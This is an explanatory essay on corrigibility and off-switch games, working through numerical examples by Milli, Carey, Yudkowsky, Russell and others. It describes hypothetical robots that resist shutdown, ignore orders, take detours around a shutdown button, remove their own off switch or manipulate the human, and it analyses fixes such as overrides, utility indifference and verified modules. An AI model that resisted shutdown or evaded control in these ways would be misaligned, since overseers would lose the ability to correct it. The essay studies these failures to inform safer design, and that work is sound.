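*ARCHES* also notes that simply ceasing to control a car or an aircraft can be extremely unsafe, and describes a safe shutdown as reaching a state from which a human can carry on safely. Reaching that state takes time, and a driver needs a moment to react before taking the wheel. Researchers at the University of Southern California used an office assistant program called Electric Elves for six months to arrange meetings and order meals. To allow for delays, its model weighed how good each person's decision was likely to be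 against the chance of getting an answer in time and the harm done by waiting.

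## How learning wears down a cautious prior

A robot has usually learned something about the human by the time it decides whether to defer, so its incentive to defer depends on its posterior. Benavoli and colleagues note that their result about noisy humans depends only on whether the posterior still contains uncertainty. However unsure a robot is at first, it can therefore stop deferring after watching someone for a while. With normal distributions, we can calculate how long that takes.

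### Counting observations

Suppose the robot's estimate of an action's utility stays at 1 and the human's noise at the switch is s = 1. The robot then defers only if σ is above about 1.07, or a variance (σ²) of about 1.15. Before it decides, the robot sees n independent estimates of the utility, each with an error variance of 4. If the prior variance is V, Bayes' rule gives a posterior variance of 1/(1/V + n/4).

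| Observations | Posterior variance if V = 4 | Posterior variance if V = 400 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 400 |
| 1 | 2 | 3.96 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.99 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.998 |

The first robot, whose prior has a variance of 4, stops deferring at the third observation. The second, whose prior has a variance of 400, stops at the fourth. Widening the prior further doesn't delay this any longer, because a prior of variance V carries as much weight as 4/V observations. The first robot's prior counts as one observation and the second's as a hundredth of one. An infinitely wide prior carries no weight, and a robot with that prior also stops deferring at the fourth observation.

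The pattern changes little if the human is rational. If interrupting her lowers her utility by 0.01, the first robot stops asking after 11 observations and the second after 12.

Priors that give weight to catastrophe wear down in a similar way. In the earlier example with a disaster of size 10,000 and a human who errs 5% of the time, the robot deferred if it put the probability of disaster between about 0.024% and 7.9%. Suppose each new piece of evidence is ten times as likely if the action is safe as if it is disastrous. A robot that starts at 1% acts alone after two pieces of evidence, and one that starts at 7% acts alone after three.

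The quality of the evidence affects how long the robot defers far more than the width of the prior does. If each observation had an error variance of 40, the robot with V = 400 would defer until the 35th observation. But if a designer makes the robot underestimate the quality of its evidence, the robot also serves people worse, as in the designer's problem.

In practice the robot's estimate moves as it learns, so it keeps asking longest about actions that make little difference, good or bad. If the estimate settles at 0.1, the robot with V = 400 defers until the 33rd observation.

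A wide prior also creates a timing problem for safety, because it makes the robot most willing to defer at the start of its work. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of how agents built on language models handle uncertainty, points out that handing over control is most useful just before an irreversible action, since less can be saved afterwards. If the irreversible decision comes after fifty routine ones, the robot may have lost its extra caution by then.

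Some uncertainty survives learning. Cohen and Hutter's agent cannot rule out its doom hypotheses because they make the same predictions as the truth until the disaster happens. A more ordinary example is a risk specific to each new action, such as whether the heating works in a particular hotel. If that risk has a variance of 1.2, the robot cannot learn about it from past observations, and the human can judge it, then the posterior variance never falls below 1.2 and the robot in the table never stops deferring.

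### Why less obedience can be a benefit

Milli and colleagues studied the same decline in their repeated game, where the robot can disobey orders, and presented it as a benefit, provided the robot's model is right. They call the game a supervision POMDP. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a step-by-step decision problem in which part of the situation is hidden from the decision-maker. An action's reward is a weighted sum of its features, such as a hotel's price and noise level, and only the human knows the weights. For most of the paper, they assume that one round has no effect on the next, so the robot never needs to experiment.

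Obedience is the probability that the robot follows an order. The autonomy advantage is how much more reward the robot earns, on average, than it would by following every order. The robot can gain an advantage only by sometimes disobeying.

Because the reward is a weighted sum, the best robot needs only the posterior average of the weights, and it picks the action that scores highest under that average. On average, it never does worse than a blindly obedient robot. A second theorem shows that as the robot's estimate of the weights approaches the truth, its advantage over the obedient robot rises to the maximum possible, and its obedience approaches the share of the human's orders that were best for her.

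Suppose Alice always prefers the same one of two hotels, one quiet and one central, but orders it only 80% of the time. Rob starts out thinking she is equally likely to prefer either. His best policy is to book whichever hotel she has ordered more often, and to follow her latest order if there is a tie.

| Alice's order | Chance that Rob follows it | Chance that Rob books the right hotel |
|---|---|---|
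| First | 100% | 80% |
| Third | 84% | 90% |
| Fifth | 81% | 94% |
| Long run | 80% | 100% |

In the long run, Rob disobeys one order in five, and each of those orders was a mistake. Milli and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with ten actions, ten features and a noisy human. The noisier the human was, the longer the robot took to reach its maximum advantage, because her orders were weaker evidence.

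An unfavourable prior can make the robot disobey from the start. If Rob begins 95% sure that Alice prefers the quiet hotel and her first order is for the central one, he is still 83% sure after the order and books the quiet one. Milli and colleagues compared this kind of robot with one that uses a maximum likelihood estimate, which ignores the prior and picks the weights that make the human's orders most probable. They proved that the maximum likelihood robot follows the first order whenever any robot that acts on an estimate of her weights would. Its choices also stay the same if the designer is wrong about how noisy she is. That mistake can change the choices of the robot with a prior, because the noise level determines how heavily her orders count against the prior. Leaving out the prior is therefore the surest way to get obedience at the start in this model, but the robot without one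 also becomes less obedient as it learns.

### Missing and extra features

The robot can learn the right weights only if it is considering the right features. Milli and colleagues added irrelevant features to some simulated robots' models and removed relevant ones from others'. Robots with extra features were more obedient than they would have been with the correct model, and still reached the maximum advantage. Robots with missing features were less obedient than they should have been, and sometimes did worse than if they had always obeyed.

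One of their examples shows how a missing feature leads to disobedience. The robot knows about two features, and its three possible actions score −1, 0 and 1 on both. The third action is best if the feature weights have a positive sum, and the first is best if the sum is negative. No weights make the middle action the single best choice, so the robot never follows an order to take it. If the actions are hotels, Alice might order the middle one because her sister works there. A robot with no feature for this treats her order as a mistake every time.

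A designer can prolong deference much more by adding features whose weights the robot must learn than by increasing the variance of its prior over the same few weights. If an action's utility depends on ten unknown weights, and each observation concerns a different mix of them, the robot needs roughly ten times as many observations as it would with one weight before it is equally sure about a new action.

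Milli and colleagues designed another robot that checks for missing features. It obeys the first ten orders whatever it believes. For each order, it checks whether an estimate based on that order alone would have led it to the same action. If the robot has the right features, the actions should nearly always match. If they often differ, the robot assumes that its model is missing something and keeps obeying. In the simulations, this robot did better than the ordinary one when features were missing and equally well when none were. It obeys because of a rule added to its program, so its deference is uncalculated in Filan's sense. The simulated humans followed the noise model that the robots assumed, so the check might work less well with real people, who make other kinds of mistakes.

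### Learning without asking

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn more about the human's utility only from her decision at the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this an important limitation. If the robot had another source of information, it might disable the switch, learn from that source, and then decide for itself whether to act.

The hotel example shows when this would be worthwhile. With Rob's prior from −40 to 60 and a noisy Alice (β = 10), asking her is worth about 16.5. Suppose Rob could instead study records of her past trips that reveal exactly what the hotel is worth to her. He would then book it only if its utility were positive, which is worth 18 on average, the same as asking an Alice who never makes mistakes. He prefers the records as long as using them lowers her utility by less than 1.5. Once he has read them, asking her could only make the decision worse,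 because she might make a mistake.

Rob has an incentive to disable the switch when he expects Alice to stop him before he has finished learning, or to overrule him by mistake afterwards. Having another source is not dangerous in itself, because he could read the records and leave the switch alone.

### The problem of fully updated deference

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has turned this possibility into a general objection. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* describes an AI that thinks three utility functions are equally likely to be the right one, where no single outcome is close to the best for all three. The AI starts to pursue the first, then sees its programmers heading for the shutdown button. It concludes that the first is wrong and assigns a probability of 50% to each of the other two.

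Suppose the AI would achieve an outcome worth 100 if it pursued the right utility function and 0 if it pursued the wrong one. People acting alone would achieve 60, because they know what they want but are less capable than the AI.

| Option | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Continue with the first utility function | 0 |
| Switch to the second | 50 |
| Switch to the third | 50 |
| Aim for a compromise between the second and third | 50 |
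| Shut down and leave it to people | 60 |
| Avoid shutdown, learn which is right, then pursue it | 95 |

The numbers are illustrative, and the last row assumes that learning lowers utility by 5. The AI would accept shutdown without the last row, even though people are less capable than it is, but resists when that row is included. It would still resist if it expected to identify the right utility function only 70% of the time, because resisting would be worth 65.

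Widening the prior makes shutting down look better against the other options, but not against the last one. With ten candidates left instead of two, a guess is worth 10, so shutting down looks much better than guessing. But the last option is still worth 95 if the AI expects to find the right candidate at the same loss. The AI also resists while it is still uncertain, because it expects to learn which candidate is right. In the counting example, a wide prior gave at least a few rounds of deference, but an AI that plans ahead this way may not defer even at the start.

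Yudkowsky argues that a designer couldn't preserve the AI's deference by making it believe that it can't learn any more. The AI accepts shutdown only if it believes that what people do depends on which utility function is right, and in that case it can learn by watching them. If it believes that their behaviour reveals nothing about the right function, it has no reason to defer to them. And if no evidence could settle the question, it acts on the average of the remaining candidates, as a robot with a fixed goal would.

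### Shutdown in a game with many rounds

Benavoli and colleagues expect their robot to need several rounds to find the best act for the human, so it becomes more useful by losing the uncertainty that made it defer. In February 2025 they planned to study the repeated game next, but in their December paper they still left it to future work.

A forum post, *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, works through a version with 100 rounds. The robot proposes one action and the human tells it to shut down. If there were only one round, it would comply. With 99 rounds left, it would rather do nothing this round and propose a second action in the next. Suppose the second action has a 10% chance of being worth 10 each time and is otherwise harmful. If the human is rational, staying on to ask is worth 0.1 × 10 × 99 = 99 on average, compared with 0 for shutting down.

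The post's remedy is to give the human a third answer, "wait", which rejects the proposal but keeps the robot on. If a rational human chooses "shut down" when she could have said "wait", she is telling the robot that none of its other actions is worth staying on for either, so it has no reason to resist shutdown.

This also tests one of Russell's replies to Yudkowsky, reported in the Astral Codex Ten blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). Russell treats "do nothing and keep observing" as one more action the robot could propose. If doing nothing is certain to be harmless, there is no problem. If it might do harm, for example by blocking a railway line, the robot has a reason to ask first. This works if the human is rational and can answer "wait".

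The shutdown command works less well when the human makes mistakes. If she gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, her "shut down" leaves a probability of about 1.2% that the second action is good. If asking carries no penalty and her mistakes are independent, the robot can ask nine more times and still have 90 rounds to use what it learns. Staying on has an expected value of about 11, so the robot ignores the command. The post adds that robots like this usually pause or ask again and are unlikely to carry out the plan she just rejected. That is much less dangerous than open defiance, but she still can't switch the robot off when she wants to.

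### Is resistance harmless if the prior is right?

Russell's main reply is that Yudkowsky's argument depends on a bad prior. A robot that starts with a weak prior and gives every serious possibility some weight should gradually approach the truth, acting cautiously and asking permission along the way. Russell adds that the prior could exclude the true utility function, as long as it included one that was 0.1% off. If maximising that function gave people at least 99.9% of the utility they could have had, they would probably still do far better than they would on their own.

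In the example with three utility functions, Russell is right if one of the three is true. People get 95 from the AI that resists and 60 from the one that shuts down, so shutting it down would leave them worse off. Yudkowsky accepts that a perfect rule for learning human values would produce an AI that serves people well. He objects that the AI would still not let anyone switch it off, so a single error in the rule could be permanent.

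Suppose that with probability q the truth is none of the three, and that the AI's final result is then worth −10,000. Resisting is worth 95(1 − q) − 10,000q on average, which is less than 60 if q is above about 0.35%. A designer who thinks q is higher than that would want the AI to accept shutdown. The AI can't reach the same conclusion, because its prior gives this case zero probability. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes faulty robots that lose their incentive to obey in a similar way.

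Russell's figure of 0.1% measures the error by how much utility people lose, so it assumes that the loss is small. The real disagreement is over whether a realistic prior would come that close, and the simulations offer some support to each side. A model with extra features still found the right answer, as Russell expects, but one with missing features sometimes did worse than plain obedience, however much it learned. Yudkowsky's worry seems more serious for a powerful system, since nobody has a complete list of what people care about. According to Arbital, as of 2017 no one had proposed a formal prior that would lead to the right values and that survived immediate criticism.

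A correct posterior might include a reason to obey, in line with Thorstad's point about agents that respect human preferences. If people dislike having their orders ignored, a robot that has learned their utility function has learned that dislike too. In the example, though, the dislike would have to be worth more than 35 to make shutdown the better choice.

Clark (2026) is less optimistic in *The Veto Variable*, arguing that even a correctly specified goal of human welfare does not by itself protect people's power to overrule an AI, because the AI could, without harming their welfare, make them less likely to use that power. The argument applies only to agents that Clark calls settled, which see no corrective value in oversight, and how common such agents will be is disputed.

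An agent can be certain of its goal without being settled in this sense, because it may still expect overseers to catch its mistakes. Suppose a robot knows Alice's utilities exactly but bungles 2% of its actions. It loses 100 on each bungled action and gains 10 on each of the others. If Alice catches 80% of the bungled actions and wrongly stops 1% of the good ones, asking her saves an average of 1.6 per action and forgoes about 0.1, so the robot should still ask.

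## What happens when the prior is wrong

A robot that knows it sometimes makes mistakes has a reason to ask before acting, but it usually can't detect a mistake in its prior, because it uses the prior to judge whether it could be mistaken. Carey built a series of small games to show how a robot with a wrong prior responds when someone tells it to shut down.

### A sign error

The games are versions of the supervision POMDP, in which the human gives an order and the robot decides whether to follow it. The robot can take a safe path or a risky one. The correct value of the risky path is 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which. In 10% of cases, a programming mistake has turned the minus sign into a plus, and the robot does not know that this could have happened.

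| | θ = 0 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe path | 1 | 1 |
| Risky path, correct formula | 2 | −50 |
| Risky path, faulty formula | 2 | 54 |

A working robot follows her orders. Without an order, it would take the safe path, because the risky one is worth −24 on average. If she orders the risky path, the robot concludes that θ is almost certainly 0 and takes that path.

The faulty robot takes the risky path whatever the human orders. Its formula values that path at 2 or more and the safe path at 1, so nothing it could learn about θ would change its choice. Convincing it that θ is 1 would only raise its estimate of the risky path's value. The robot is very uncertain about that value, which it thinks could be 2 or 54, but it gives no probability to the −50 that she would actually suffer.

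She loses 50 when the robot is faulty and θ is 1, which happens 5% of the time and lowers her average by 2.5. She gains at most 2 in any other case, so she loses on average however she plays. If she always orders the better path, the game's expected value is 0.9 × 1.5 + 0.1 × (−24) = −1.05.

Putting a shutdown button partway along the risky path doesn't help. Shutting down is worth 0 and the faulty robot expects at least 2 from continuing, so it treats her order to shut down as one of her rare mistakes. The error here is in the utility formula, but Carey points out that an error in the prior could cause the same failure. A prior split evenly between 2 and 54 for the risky path would produce this behaviour.

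### Attempts at a repair

The simplest repair is an override that makes the robot shut down whenever the human tells it to at the button. She can then order the safe path, followed by a shutdown. A working robot takes the safe path and earns 1. A faulty one takes the risky path, stops at the button and earns 0. The game is therefore worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. She could raise the value to 1.45 by ordering the risky path whenever θ is 0 and letting the robot finish.

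The override fails if the robot can go around the button. The faulty robot has a reason to do this, because it knows that the human sometimes gives orders by mistake. If it expects a mistaken shutdown 0.5% of the time and values the rest of the path at 28 on average, passing the button lowers its expected value by 0.14. It will take any detour that lowers its expected value by less than that.

Carey then considers rewarding the robot for shutting down. With a reward of 100, both the faulty robot and the working one go to the button and switch themselves off, so the human gets nothing from either. A smaller reward wouldn't solve this, because it would have to be about 28 for the faulty robot to accept being shut down. A working robot never expects more than 2 from its task, so it would still switch itself off.

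A subtler method, Stuart Armstrong's utility indifference, gives the robot the utility it would have expected from continuing from the button, so the faulty robot loses nothing if she shuts it down. If the detour would lower its utility by 0.01, it goes to the button and the override works. But if the detour would raise its utility by 0.01, perhaps because it can use the button's parts for something else, it takes the detour.

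The table shows what each version is worth to her if she orders the safe path and then a shutdown.

| Version of the game | Expected value to the human |
|---|---|
| Button without an override | −1.5 |
| Override, no way round the button | 0.9 |
| Override, free detour | −1.5 |
| Free detour, reward of 100 for shutting down | 0 |
| Compensation, detour costs 0.01 | 0.9 |
| Compensation, detour gains 0.01 | −1.5 |

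A change of 0.02 in the robot's rewards therefore determines whether she gains or loses from the game. Designers could continually adjust the compensation to keep the robot exactly indifferent to shutdown, but then its preferences wouldn't determine what it does. They could let the human break the ties, but she would then have to decide every time an action might affect the chance of shutdown, which defeats the purpose of an independent robot. The detour can also represent the robot removing its own off switch or building a successor without one.

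*Corrigibility Transformation* proposes a newer fix. The method lets the robot refuse any shutdown request without penalty, so it has no reason to avoid requests. It then scores each action by what the robot would achieve if it refused, and adds a small bonus for accepting. In one example, a robot crosses a grid towards a target and passes a tile that may trigger a shutdown request. A robot that cannot refuse requests first detours to disable them, and one that earns a reward for accepting goes back to trigger more. A robot using this method goes straight to the target and accepts any request it gets.

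In Carey's game, this would stop the robot from taking any detour that lowers its score, because it would no longer have a reason to avoid a mistaken shutdown. It might still take a detour that left its score unchanged, since that would tie with the route past the button, and it would prefer one that raised its score by 0.01. A footnote in the paper therefore stresses that blocking a request must always carry at least a small penalty.

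In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) makes shutdown the AI's main goal but keeps the button out of easy reach. The AI works inside a deliberately weak enclosure. Any ability that would worry its designers, such as unrestricted access to the web, should also let it break out and switch itself off. A less capable AI can't get out, so it pursues its second goal, being useful.

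That protects more against unexpected ability than against a wrong prior. If a robot with the sign error couldn't reach the button, it would still take the risky path. Conitzer also worries that people might come to depend on such an AI before it works out how to shut itself down.

### Errors that evidence cannot correct

Suppose the robot gave the faulty formula a 99% probability and the correct one 1%, instead of being certain of the faulty one. The risky path would have a 0.5% chance of being worth −50. If the human orders a shutdown by mistake 0.5% of the time, a single shutdown order raises that chance to about 50%. Continuing is now worth about −11 on average, so the robot shuts down. If the correct formula starts with a probability of zero, even a thousand orders won't have this effect.

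The statistician Dennis Lindley advised giving zero probability only to things that are logically impossible, and called this Cromwell's rule. It is good advice for designers of priors, but they can't follow it completely. Carey argues that a robot would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and that no computer can reason over all possible worlds and values. Programmers will have to use shortcuts, and each shortcut may leave out something important or contain a bug.

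People need an off switch most when other precautions have failed, and a faulty prior is one such failure. This is a problem for anyone who relies on the prior for safety. Designing a prior that favours deferring, as Benavoli and colleagues suggest, could make up for what the designer doesn't know about a particular customer, but not for the designer's mistakes in writing that prior.

Giving the truth some probability may not be enough either if the robot has to act before it has learned much. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) describe a person and a robot taking turns to build one of two shapes from blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. To build shape A, the person must put the next block at the side. To build shape B, she could put it at the side or on top.

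Suppose she wants A, but the robot starts out 70% sure that she wants B. If she puts a block on top, the robot concludes that she wants B. If she puts one at the side, the robot still thinks B is more likely. It expects someone building A to always make this move and someone building B to make it half the time, so the probability of A rises from 30% to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.35), or about 46%. The robot therefore builds B whichever move she makes, however rational it believes her to be. The same happens whenever the robot starts out more than two-thirds sure of the wrong shape.

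If they played again and she still wanted A, another block at the side would raise the probability of A to 63% and the robot would build the right shape. One wrong structure hardly matters with toy blocks, but it would matter if the robot couldn't take it down. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac fix the problem by having the robot assume that she chooses her moves partly to inform it. The robot would then expect someone who wanted B to put a block on top, so it would take a block at the side to mean A.

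The weight a designer should give Carey's games depends on how common such errors are. The 10% fault rate is an assumption. Without a button, the game is a loss for her only if more than about 6% of robots are faulty.

Thorstad doubts that errors this bad are likely in a capable agent. A request to shut down should itself raise the agent's estimate of the danger, especially if the request is emphatic. An agent could sometimes act against people's wishes without causing a catastrophe. To keep resisting shutdown, it would have to be badly confused about human preferences or largely indifferent to them, and Thorstad thinks anyone predicting catastrophe must argue for that assumption.

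Carey's faulty robot is badly confused in this way. The games show that a small programming error can cause such confusion, but they provide no evidence about how often it would survive testing. An independent off switch still seems well justified, because in the game it raises the expected value by 25 times the probability of a fault and has no downside if there is no fault.

### Can the robot detect its own error?

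The check for missing features by Milli and colleagues would catch this sign error. If θ is 1, the human keeps ordering the safe path. That path is never the best choice under the faulty formula, so the robot's model fails to predict her orders and the robot keeps obeying. Milli and colleagues call the general method policy mixing because it mixes obedience with independent judgement. In a simpler form of policy mixing, the robot obeys with a probability that shrinks towards zero, so the protection eventually ends even if the model is wrong.

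Carey gives an example that defeats the check. In every round, the human chooses between a better action and a worse one. A programming error makes the robot treat the two as the same action, and whenever it performs that action, it does the worse one. Each time the human orders the better action, the robot's model appears to have predicted the order perfectly. The robot therefore passes the check, stops taking orders and does the worse action from then on. If the better action is shutting down, the robot passes the check but will never shut down.

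Another test is whether any of the robot's hypotheses explains the human's behaviour well. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) tried this with people guiding a robotic arm, and found that it helped the arm detect when none of its hypotheses explained what they were doing. The arm then learned less from them. That is sensible if someone bumps the arm by accident, but it would be the wrong response in Carey's game, because the robot would disregard the orders it couldn't explain and fall back on its faulty formula. The method also can't distinguish a missing hypothesis from a wrong model of how people behave.

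### A small verified module

Carey instead proposes making shutdown depend on one small piece of software, simple enough for programmers to verify rigorously. It would watch for shutdown commands and override everything else. The rest of the robot would need a slight incentive to keep this module and no incentive to remove, damage or ignore it. All of this should hold even if the prior, the utility formula or the list of possible actions is wrong.

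Carey thinks such a robot is quite feasible within an assistance game, but does not design one. The override in the repaired game already does the first part. Removing the robot's incentive to avoid the module is much harder, because the faulty beliefs that make the module necessary also create that incentive. Programmers can verify a few hundred lines of code, but they can't easily verify whether a capable robot will try to avoid running them.

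Clark discusses another approach, from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, in which training rewards deference directly and penalises attempts to avoid shutdown. The robot would not need a correct prior for this to work, but the deference it learned would have to carry over to situations unlike those in training. That may fail because nobody can anticipate every situation, which is also why a prior may fail.

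### Wrong assumptions about the human

A robot can have the right prior over utilities and still be wrong about the person giving the orders. The forum post behind the 100-round game argues that the proof of deference assumes there is only one round, the human is rational, and the robot loses nothing by asking her. Relaxing any of these assumptions can stop the robot from deferring. In the 100-round game, the robot had reason to stay on because there were many rounds, and reason to discount the human's orders because she made mistakes.

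The second and third assumptions are also in tension. A person can judge a single small step fairly reliably, but may easily miss a flaw in a long plan, so the robot should ask about one step at a time. But suppose that tidying a kitchen takes 200 steps, and each question lowers the person's utility by 0.1. Asking before every step would lower it by 20, probably more than the tidy kitchen is worth to her. The best robot will therefore take some steps without asking. The post questions whether that should count as a failure, and suggests treating corrigibility as a matter of degree.

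A designer who tries to restore deference by making the robot believe that the human never errs introduces a new error, because the robot then assigns zero probability to mistakes she can make. Suppose a plan has a 10% chance of being good and she gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. If she approves the plan, the chance that it is good rises to 50%, but a robot that thinks she is infallible becomes certain that it is good. If the plan has a harmful side effect, the robot also concludes that she is happy with it. If she objects later, the robot can't conclude that her approval was a mistake, because it has already ruled that out.

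A commenter on the post replied that human mistakes do little harm by themselves if the robot knows exactly how the person makes them. No designer will have a perfect model of human error, so it matters how wrong the model can be. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives exact conditions under which a robot can still infer someone's goals using an inaccurate model of their behaviour.

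### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, define a requirement that does not mention the robot's prior. They call it shutdown instructability. It is weaker than corrigibility as Soares and others described it, since it concerns only how the robot behaves and not what it is trying to do. It has three parts:

- Obedience means that the robot shuts down whenever the human asks, including in situations where she would not normally ask.
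- Vigilance means that she asks whenever, given what she knows, shutting down has higher expected utility than letting the robot continue. The robot must make sure that she is in a position to do this.
- Caution means that shutting the robot down has an expected utility of at least 0.

Together, these conditions guarantee that the robot does no harm on average. If continuing would be worse than shutting down, a vigilant human asks the robot to shut down and an obedient robot complies. In all other cases, continuing is at least as good as shutting down. The robot therefore does at least as well as one that always shuts down, and caution ensures that always shutting down is worth at least 0. Without caution, a robot could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable.

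An example shows how leaving the human alone and doing as she says protects against a wrong prior about her. She wants one of three things, and the robot can either leave her alone or manipulate her before she says which. Manipulation shifts her answer to the next option on the list in one version of the game and has no effect in the other. An assistance-game robot manipulates her in both versions, because it expects to correct for any shift in her answer and get slightly more utility than it would by leaving her alone. If it is wrong about which version it is in, it misreads her answer and the expected utility is −2/3. A robot that leaves her alone and does as she says gets 2/3 in both versions.

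The requirement still allows some manipulation. A robot could cure cancer and also manipulate the human into giving it more computing power, as long as she would prefer both to shutting it down. Meeting the requirement also takes constant human supervision. Carey and Everitt define a looser property, shutdown alignment, for robots that shut down when they should without waiting for an instruction. Such a robot may ignore what the human says if it thinks it knows what she wants, so she has less protection if she changes her mind.

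Carey and Everitt propose an algorithm that picks the most useful behaviour meeting all three conditions. But vigilance and caution are defined by the human's true utilities, which the designer doesn't know. A designer who knew them could build a robot to maximise them directly. In practice the robot would need substitutes, such as AI advisers that debate the merits of a plan in front of her, or penalties for actions with large or irreversible effects. Carey and Everitt expect some of these methods to fall short, because the guarantee requires her to be vigilant with probability 1.

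The robot must also know what counts as shutting down. Cutting its power could be dangerous, as in the example of the city's electrical grid, and may not stop the work if the robot has passed it to other agents.

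## Whether human and robot know each other's priors

A robot with an accurate prior can still serve someone badly if they misjudge each other's beliefs. When Rob asks Alice whether to book a hotel, she may think the question is routine, or she may take it as a sign that something is wrong. The correct interpretation depends on how confident Rob usually is. Most models of deference rule out this misunderstanding by assuming that the robot's prior is common knowledge, an assumption that comes from game theory.

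### Harsanyi's lottery

*Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III. Part I* (Harsanyi, 1967) describes the problem that players often don't know each other's goals. Suppose two firms compete on price and neither knows the other's costs. The first firm's best price depends on what it expects the second firm's costs to be. It also depends on what it thinks the second firm expects the first firm's costs to be, on what it thinks the second firm thinks the first firm expects, and so on without end.

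Harsanyi replaced this endless sequence with a lottery. Before the game starts, Nature draws a "type" for each firm from a single joint distribution. A firm's type covers its costs and what it knows about its rival. Each firm sees only its own type, but both know the distribution, so each can use Bayes' rule to work out what the other probably believes. Harsanyi also described the lottery as drawing each player at random from a population of different types.

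In the off-switch game, nature draws a customer from a population. The customer knows her own utility, but the robot knows only how utility varies across the population.

The lottery works only if a single distribution could have produced all the players' beliefs. Harsanyi called such games consistent, and proved in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by ‘Bayesian’ Players, Part III* that the distribution is then essentially unique. The theory also extends to inconsistent games. For example, a game is inconsistent if one player is certain of something false about another's beliefs, because a player who starts from the correct lottery and updates by Bayes' rule never gives zero probability to what Nature actually drew.

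### The dispute over common priors

In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) defined common knowledge precisely and showed how much a common prior implies. An event becomes common knowledge if, for example, two people are both present when it happens and see each other there. It isn't enough for both to know about it, because one may not know that the other knows. If Alice reads about Rob's prior in the manual, she knows it, but Rob doesn't know that she does.

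Aumann proved that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for some event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal. Suppose two people start out thinking every possible bias of a coin is equally likely, and each tosses it once in private. One sees heads and now thinks the next toss has a 2/3 chance of heads, while the other sees tails and thinks the chance is 1/3. When they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2.

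Suppose Rob keeps saying that a hotel will probably suit Alice and she keeps saying that it won't, even after they have exchanged their probabilities many times. The theorem implies that either they started from different priors or one thinks the other is reasoning badly. Aumann considers both explanations for disagreements between people. A robot that assumes a common prior can't consider the first explanation, so it is likely to attribute her objections to human error, as Carey's faulty robot did.

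Economists have long disagreed about whether rational people must share a prior. According to Aumann, Harsanyi argued that people who have always had exactly the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asked why economists had let utilities differ between people but not probabilities, when the standard theory derives both separately for each person. He thought perhaps the most compelling argument against common priors was that they would make open disagreement impossible, although apparently rational people openly disagree all the time. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* follows Morris in rejecting the claim that "anything can happen" without a common prior.

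Hanson (2006) defended common priors on different grounds, arguing that rational agents who agree enough about the origins of their priors must have the same priors. For this argument to apply to Rob and Alice, Rob would need beliefs about how his designer chose his prior and how that prior might have been different. The robots in the off-switch games have no such beliefs.

### Two assumptions in one

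In a 2018 talk, *Taking Incomplete Information Seriously*, Morris distinguished between games where players lack some information but have common knowledge of the game's structure, and games with no common knowledge at all. Nearly all models of deference are of the first kind. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) call it a standard assumption that the structure, including the prior, is common knowledge. In the signalling game, this common knowledge includes the mean function, the kernel and the typical size of the human's errors.

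Harsanyi's lottery assumes that the prior is accurate and that both players know it. In practice, either assumption could fail without the other, since a company could publish a prior that is wrong about its customers or keep an accurate one secret. Benavoli and colleagues point out that, in their game, a robot with no uncertainty must know the human's utility perfectly. This follows only because the game makes both assumptions. They add that their conclusions about when to defer would still hold if a robot with no uncertainty could be wrong.

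In the basic off-switch game, a rational human doesn't need to know the robot's prior, because her best answer depends only on her own utility. The basic result therefore holds even if people don't know the prior, as Benavoli and colleagues expect they won't in practice.

Alice's beliefs about the prior start to matter when she chooses what to tell Rob. Suppose she is sure that a hotel is worth 12 to her, but Rob assumes that customers' estimates are noisy and halves them. Rob will use her estimate to compare the hotel with others and then book one without asking again. If she says 12, Rob values the hotel at 6 and wrongly passes it over for any hotel worth between 6 and 12. If she says 24, Rob reaches the right value. But if Rob takes estimates at face value, saying 24 leads him to choose this hotel over better ones. And if Rob learns that customers double their estimates and starts dividing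 by four, she has to say 48, and so on in the endless sequence that Harsanyi wanted to avoid.

The proof by Benavoli and colleagues that honest messages are best doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that both players know the prior and that the human makes no random errors. If those conditions might not hold, a designer could have the robot state how it interpreted Alice's message, so that she can correct the interpretation instead of guessing at it.

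### When a question is a warning

A human may also be unsure how an action will turn out, and then she can learn something from the fact that the robot asks. Suppose Alice and Beth are both light sleepers who book hotels through Rob. One hotel in five has building work next door. A quiet hotel is worth 10 to each of them, and one with building work is worth −20. Rob can see whether there is building work, but they can't, and Rob's only question is "Shall I book it?"

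Rob's prior determines when he asks. If he is confident that everyone likes quiet hotels, he books those without asking and asks only about the others. If his prior is wide even for quiet hotels, he asks every time.

Alice thinks Rob is confident, so she takes his question as a warning that there is building work and refuses. Beth thinks Rob always asks, so she learns nothing from the question. She calculates that the hotel is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4 on average, and approves. Both women reason correctly from what they believe about Rob, and they have the same tastes. The table shows the average utility each of them gets.

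| | Alice, who thinks Rob is confident | Beth, who thinks Rob always asks |
|---|---|---|
| Rob is confident | 8 | 4 |
| Rob always asks | 0 | 4 |

When Rob is confident, he serves Alice well but books Beth into hotels with building work. If he always asks, Alice never gets a hotel. Either mistake about his prior lowers the average by 4.

The table also shows a drawback of wide priors. Customers who understand Rob correctly get 8 with the confident Rob but only 4 with the Rob who always asks, because a question he asks every time doesn't warn them of anything. A designer who widens the prior to make the robot defer more therefore makes each question less informative, unless the robot also explains why it is asking.

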